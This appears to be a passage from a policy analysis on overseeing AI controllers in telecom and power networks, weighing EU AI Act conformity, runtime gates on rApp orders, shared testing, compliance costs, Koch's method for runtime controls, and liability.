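Of these regimes, a mandatory gate on each decision depends least on anyone's general competence. Das argues that a successful login doesn't authorize an AI controller to cause every consequence it can. An rApp from a careful supplier, running in a well-managed network, can still order the emergency cell off. The gate can stop that order without access to the model, and under Sharma's proposal the management system could intercept orders without any change to the rApp. Each check also leaves a record of the scores, the validators' answers and the reasons. Sharma offers these records as evidence for the AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight, assuming that AI managing telecom networks is likely to be high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, most such AI isn't high-risk, so the legal incentive to install a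 gate is weaker than Sharma supposes, though the safety argument for a gate doesn't depend on that incentive.

Shared testing deals with failures that no company can find alone, such as the overloaded edge node. Without shared testing, companies already bear costs that, according to NICT, include negotiating over blame after a failure. NICT also expects a shared platform to spread lessons, so if one operator learns that a concert and a power shortage together overload a node, others could avoid the same mistake.

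### Where they disagree

The four positions are largely compatible, since an operator could buy an assessed product, follow CISA's guidance, gate its orders and test with its neighbours. They differ on who has the burden of proof, how long evidence stays valid, and whether a company may check itself.

The regimes place the burden of proof differently when nobody has evidence that an rApp is safe. Under EU law, a supplier can't sell it as a high-risk system. Under voluntary guidance, the operator may run it, and a regulator who objects has to find a breach of some other rule. Under Das's scheme, each order the rApp issues stays blocked until that order passes. Under NICT's proposal, the companies negotiate.

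The EU position is less strict than it looks, because the burden of proof moves to the regulator as soon as a supplier decides, perhaps without documenting it, that its rApp isn't a safety component. This does little harm for most network optimisation. But if switching off a cell could cut off an emergency service, the burden should stay with whoever wants to switch it off, since they gain from the saving while the people who depend on the cell bear the risk.

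EU law treats pre-deployment evidence as valid until someone substantially modifies the system, which suits a frozen model in an unchanged network. NICT doubts that such evidence still holds after the next round of learning, a more suitable view for a model that keeps learning. A gate also depends on earlier work, because someone wrote its rules and compiled its list of cells beforehand, and both go out of date. Its advantage is that an operator can check and correct the list in minutes, which nobody can do with a neural network.

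The last disagreement is over how independent assessors must be. The EU lets infrastructure suppliers assess themselves. Sharma bars an agent from validating its own orders but lets the same operator own all the validators. NICT wants a platform that no supplier controls. In the Gujarat trial, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often filed false reports, which supports NICT's view.

A checker's independence matters less when someone else can easily repeat the check. If the operator gives its regulator the coverage map and the list of cells that stay on, the regulator can rerun the comparison in an afternoon, so it hardly matters who ran it first. But whether a supplier's risk analysis was thorough enough is a matter of judgement, so it is a real problem if the checker needs the supplier's next contract. Outside assessors are scarce, so it makes sense to use them mainly for such judgements.

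### What is known about costs

According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of its rules had not yet begun to apply. The duties for infrastructure systems still don't apply, so the available figures are 2021 forecasts for an earlier draft of the law.

In that year the European Commission assumed an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and the conformity assessment another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5–9% of the system's value. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives similar figures, with compliance costing up to 4–5% of the investment and verification 2–5%. These supplier costs exclude human oversight, which the user pays for. An overview table from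 the European Commission also lists recurring compliance costs of €5,000 to €8,000 per application, presumably each year, and €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality management system.

Critics gave far higher figures. Tech Monitor quotes the Commission's own supporting study, which estimates that a quality management system and the conformity assessment for one product cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. The upper figure plus one year's cost comes to €401,450, which is probably the source of the "up to €400,000" for a small business that one think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, publicised and another, CEPS (2021), called too high.

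Most of the gap comes from the quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one. ITIF is affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, so it is a party to the dispute. Both sides could be right about different suppliers. A large maker of network equipment almost certainly has such a system, while a ten-person company that sells one rApp may have to build one from scratch. The Commission has since proposed extending simplified quality management, previously allowed only for the very smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones.

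Newer evidence is limited. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. If they had to comply without harmonised standards, 20% expected their costs to be at least 80% higher, and 26.67% expected an increase of 20% to 50%. The whole survey received 44 responses, and these percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this question, so the 20% represents three or six companies.

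The KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value for the product". The example comes from a lobby group and gives no amount. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital laws, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI verification.

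No comparable cost figures seem to exist for runtime checks, formal proof or NICT's platform. Tests of the research prototypes measured delays and broken rules, not money. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas of the mobile operators' alliance NGMN point out that operators pay for language models by the amount of text processed. An engineer who has used up a monthly allowance can stop, but an agent managing service quality could disrupt a live network if its allowance ran out. Likewise, if an operator uses a language model as a validator and its budget runs out, the gate has to block every order or let them all through.

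No one appears to have measured how many outages each method prevents. Without that figure, it is hard to test claims that verification costs too much or too little.

### Koch's method for sorting requirements

An operator with a long list of requirements has to decide which of them a machine can enforce on each order. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for AI agents that also suits network controllers. Koch's starting point is that an organisation can satisfy a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. The method has five steps:

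1. Take one objective from a standard, a law or the company's own policy.
2. Rewrite it as a precise control.
3. Judge whether a runtime check could enforce it.
4. Assign it to one or more layers: general objectives, design, runtime, or later review.
5. Name the evidence the control will produce and the person who answers for it.

The precise control in the second step has seven parts:

*κ* = (*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*)

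For the objective "keep emergency services reachable", a rule could allow the energy-saving rApp (*a*) to switch off (*x*) a small cell (*r*) only if another working cell covers the same area (*φ*). Otherwise the check would deny the order (*δ*) and store a signed record of the coverage data it used (*ε*). The head of radio planning would be responsible for the rule (*o*).

For the third step Koch gives six criteria. Applied to this rule and to a vaguer one, they lead to opposite results:

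| Criterion | "Never switch off the last cell covering an area" | "Energy saving must not treat rural customers unfairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the harm | Immediate | Builds up over months |
| Can a machine observe what matters beforehand? | Yes, if the coverage data are right | No; it takes comparisons and complaints |
| Is the rule clear-cut? | Yes | No |
| Does it need human judgement? | Hardly | Yes |
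| Can people undo a mistake? | Not a failed emergency call | Mostly, by changing the policy |
| Is the evidence clear? | One order, one record | Many orders, no single cause |

The coverage rule belongs in a runtime check, but people should judge fairness and could do so by reviewing each quarter how often rural and urban customers lose speed. A machine rule such as "no area may lose more than 5% of its speed" would be easy to write but might not capture the purpose of the fairness objective. Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default.

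Koch's own example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. A runtime check can stop orders to unapproved vendors and hold purchases above €5,000 for approval, but an audit has to check whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. The example also shows that a runtime check works better if the design already limits what the agent can do, for instance by giving it access only to purchasing tools. Likewise, an energy-saving rApp could have credentials that don't work on sole-coverage cells, so an order to switch off such a cell would fail even if the gate were out of service.

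Reindl and Klas similarly consider a provable identity and narrowly limited rights for each agent a basic requirement in live networks with several agents. NGMN doesn't know how many operators have introduced agent identities.

Koch presents the method as a design aid and hasn't tested it on a real deployment. The criteria have no weights, so two engineers could disagree when some criteria support a runtime check and others count against it. Koch acknowledges that the rewriting in the second step can also lose something. The control above doesn't cover a remaining cell that reaches the whole valley but is too congested to accept a call.

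### Three decisions

For **millisecond scheduling**, the evidence has to come mainly from before and after the decision, because a rule check like Vijay and Ethiraj's is far too slow to run within a one-millisecond time slot. The operator can instead build a few fixed limits into the scheduler, such as a minimum share of capacity for emergency traffic, so that no allocation can break them.

Testing suits this controller well because the controller makes so many decisions, provided that the tests cover many different traffic situations. In service, a monitor can check every few seconds how many users get too little speed, and hand over to a conventional scheduler if that number exceeds a set limit. A proof is worth attempting if the model is small. The operator gives up the ability to explain any single allocation, which matters little when the next slot replaces it. A regulator should ask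 for statistics and a demonstration of the handover.

Cell switch-off is the best candidate for a gate because the shutdown is slow enough that a one-second check makes almost no difference. The gate should test whether the remaining cells would still cover the area, taking into account shutdowns that other controllers have already scheduled, and refuse the shutdown if its data are old. The rApp also needs to be tested beforehand on networks that contain sole-coverage cells, and released in stages.

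According to Ericsson's *Networks that reason and act* (2026), human oversight will remain essential as operators move to higher levels of autonomy. For cell shutdowns, oversight would be most useful if people reviewed changes to the list of sole-coverage cells. If the network switches off 5,000 cells a night and the list changes ten times a week, people can properly examine the ten changes but not the week's 35,000 shutdown orders. An auditor can compare the list with signal measurements from an outside source, and test phones can reveal coverage gaps that no list contains. If the rApp counts as high-risk, conformity assessment adds the supplier's risk analysis, but the operator needs the other measures either way.

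A **grid reconfiguration** is rarer, slower and potentially more harmful if it goes wrong. Little published evidence covers AI that switches a live grid, so the checks suggested here rest mostly on reasoning. A conventional program should calculate the power flows after every switching step, and again for the loss of any one further line. If the plan passes, an engineer compares it with the older rule-based scheme's plan and decides whether to use it.

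The operator also needs a deadline for approving the AI's plan, because doing nothing is not a safe default here. Suppose a line will overload in 30 minutes and the older scheme takes 8 minutes to relieve it. If nobody has approved the AI's plan after 20 minutes, the older scheme should act, which leaves 2 minutes to spare.

If every plan is checked this way, a proof about the AI itself adds little, unless the operator also uses a neural network to calculate the power flows, because the check and the plan could then share an error. Power also flows across company borders, so neighbouring grid companies should rehearse such plans together. Mandatory outside audits are easiest to justify for this decision, since a failure can spread to people who never chose the operator. Checking slows decisions, and on some evenings the AI's better plan will lapse because an engineer was busy.

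### A small operator

An island operator with 50 cells, making one switch-off decision per cell per night, would need more than 16 years to collect 300,000 decisions, so it couldn't establish a low failure rate from its own experience. It would also have few cells over which to spread fixed costs. If it built its own high-risk controller, the top of the Commission's 2021 range, €14,500, would come to €290 per cell, compared with €1.45 for an operator with 10,000 cells. The supporting study's figure of €330,050 would come to about €6,600 per cell for the island operator and €33 for the larger one.

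A small operator should therefore buy the controller but give it less authority. If five of the 50 cells are the only ones covering their areas, the operator can exclude them from energy saving. It gives up roughly a tenth of the possible saving and prevents the controller's most dangerous orders. For the other 45, Sharma suggests that operators without several AI validators use simple rules or a coverage-checking program they already own. One such program with good data is probably more useful to a small operator than three AI validators it can't maintain.

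Small operators have to get other evidence from outside. They can ask the supplier for test results from networks with similar terrain, and several could share a test laboratory or an auditor. Product law helps them more than it helps large operators, because they have the least power to demand documents in a negotiation. Guidance helps them least, because their few staff have to find time to apply it.

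Small operators can also affect their larger partners. Reindl and Klas expect that when a call crosses two networks, the slower network's manual repairs may limit the quality anyone can guarantee. If one network repairs a fault in a minute and the other takes two hours, the customer waits two hours. A company that promises a business customer service across both networks should therefore base the promise on the slower one.

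### Liability and the certificate that replaces vigilance

None of these methods determines who compensates a person whose emergency call fails. In 2021 the European Commission left liability for AI to separate future rules. A court may consider a declaration of conformity or an audit certificate without treating it as conclusive.

A certificate can make a network less safe if it weakens the operator's incentive to keep checking for failures. Suppose a serious coverage failure costs €2 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Test phones in remote valleys cost €80,000 a year and would reduce the chance to 4%. They save an average of €120,000 a year (6% of €2 million), so an operator that bears the whole loss will buy them. If a certificate lets the operator pass half the loss on to the supplier or an insurer, its own saving falls to €60,000, which is less than the phones cost.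 The operator can then go without them and break no rule, leaving people in the valleys at greater risk of losing coverage.

The supplier or insurer then has a reason to insist on the test phones and could make them a condition of the contract. This works only if they know the valley exists. No study seems to have measured how often certificates make people less vigilant about AI in infrastructure.

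Liability can also distort the checks. If a gate's supplier has to pay for every harmful order the gate lets through but not for useful repairs it blocks, the supplier will set it to block too much. Even an accurate monitor stops many safe orders, so this could prolong outages. Where a human must approve orders, a company may be tempted to present an engineer who had two seconds to approve one as the person who made the decision. The record should include how long the engineer had and what the screen showed.

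Good records may prove a mistake by whoever keeps them, so an operator with poor logs could come out of a dispute better than a careful one. A regulator can correct this by presuming against a party that fails to produce records it was supposed to keep, and a contract can include the same rule.

Under a similar rule, a certificate could name the software version, cells and network conditions it covers, and lapse for the affected part of the network when those conditions change, for example when a mast closes.
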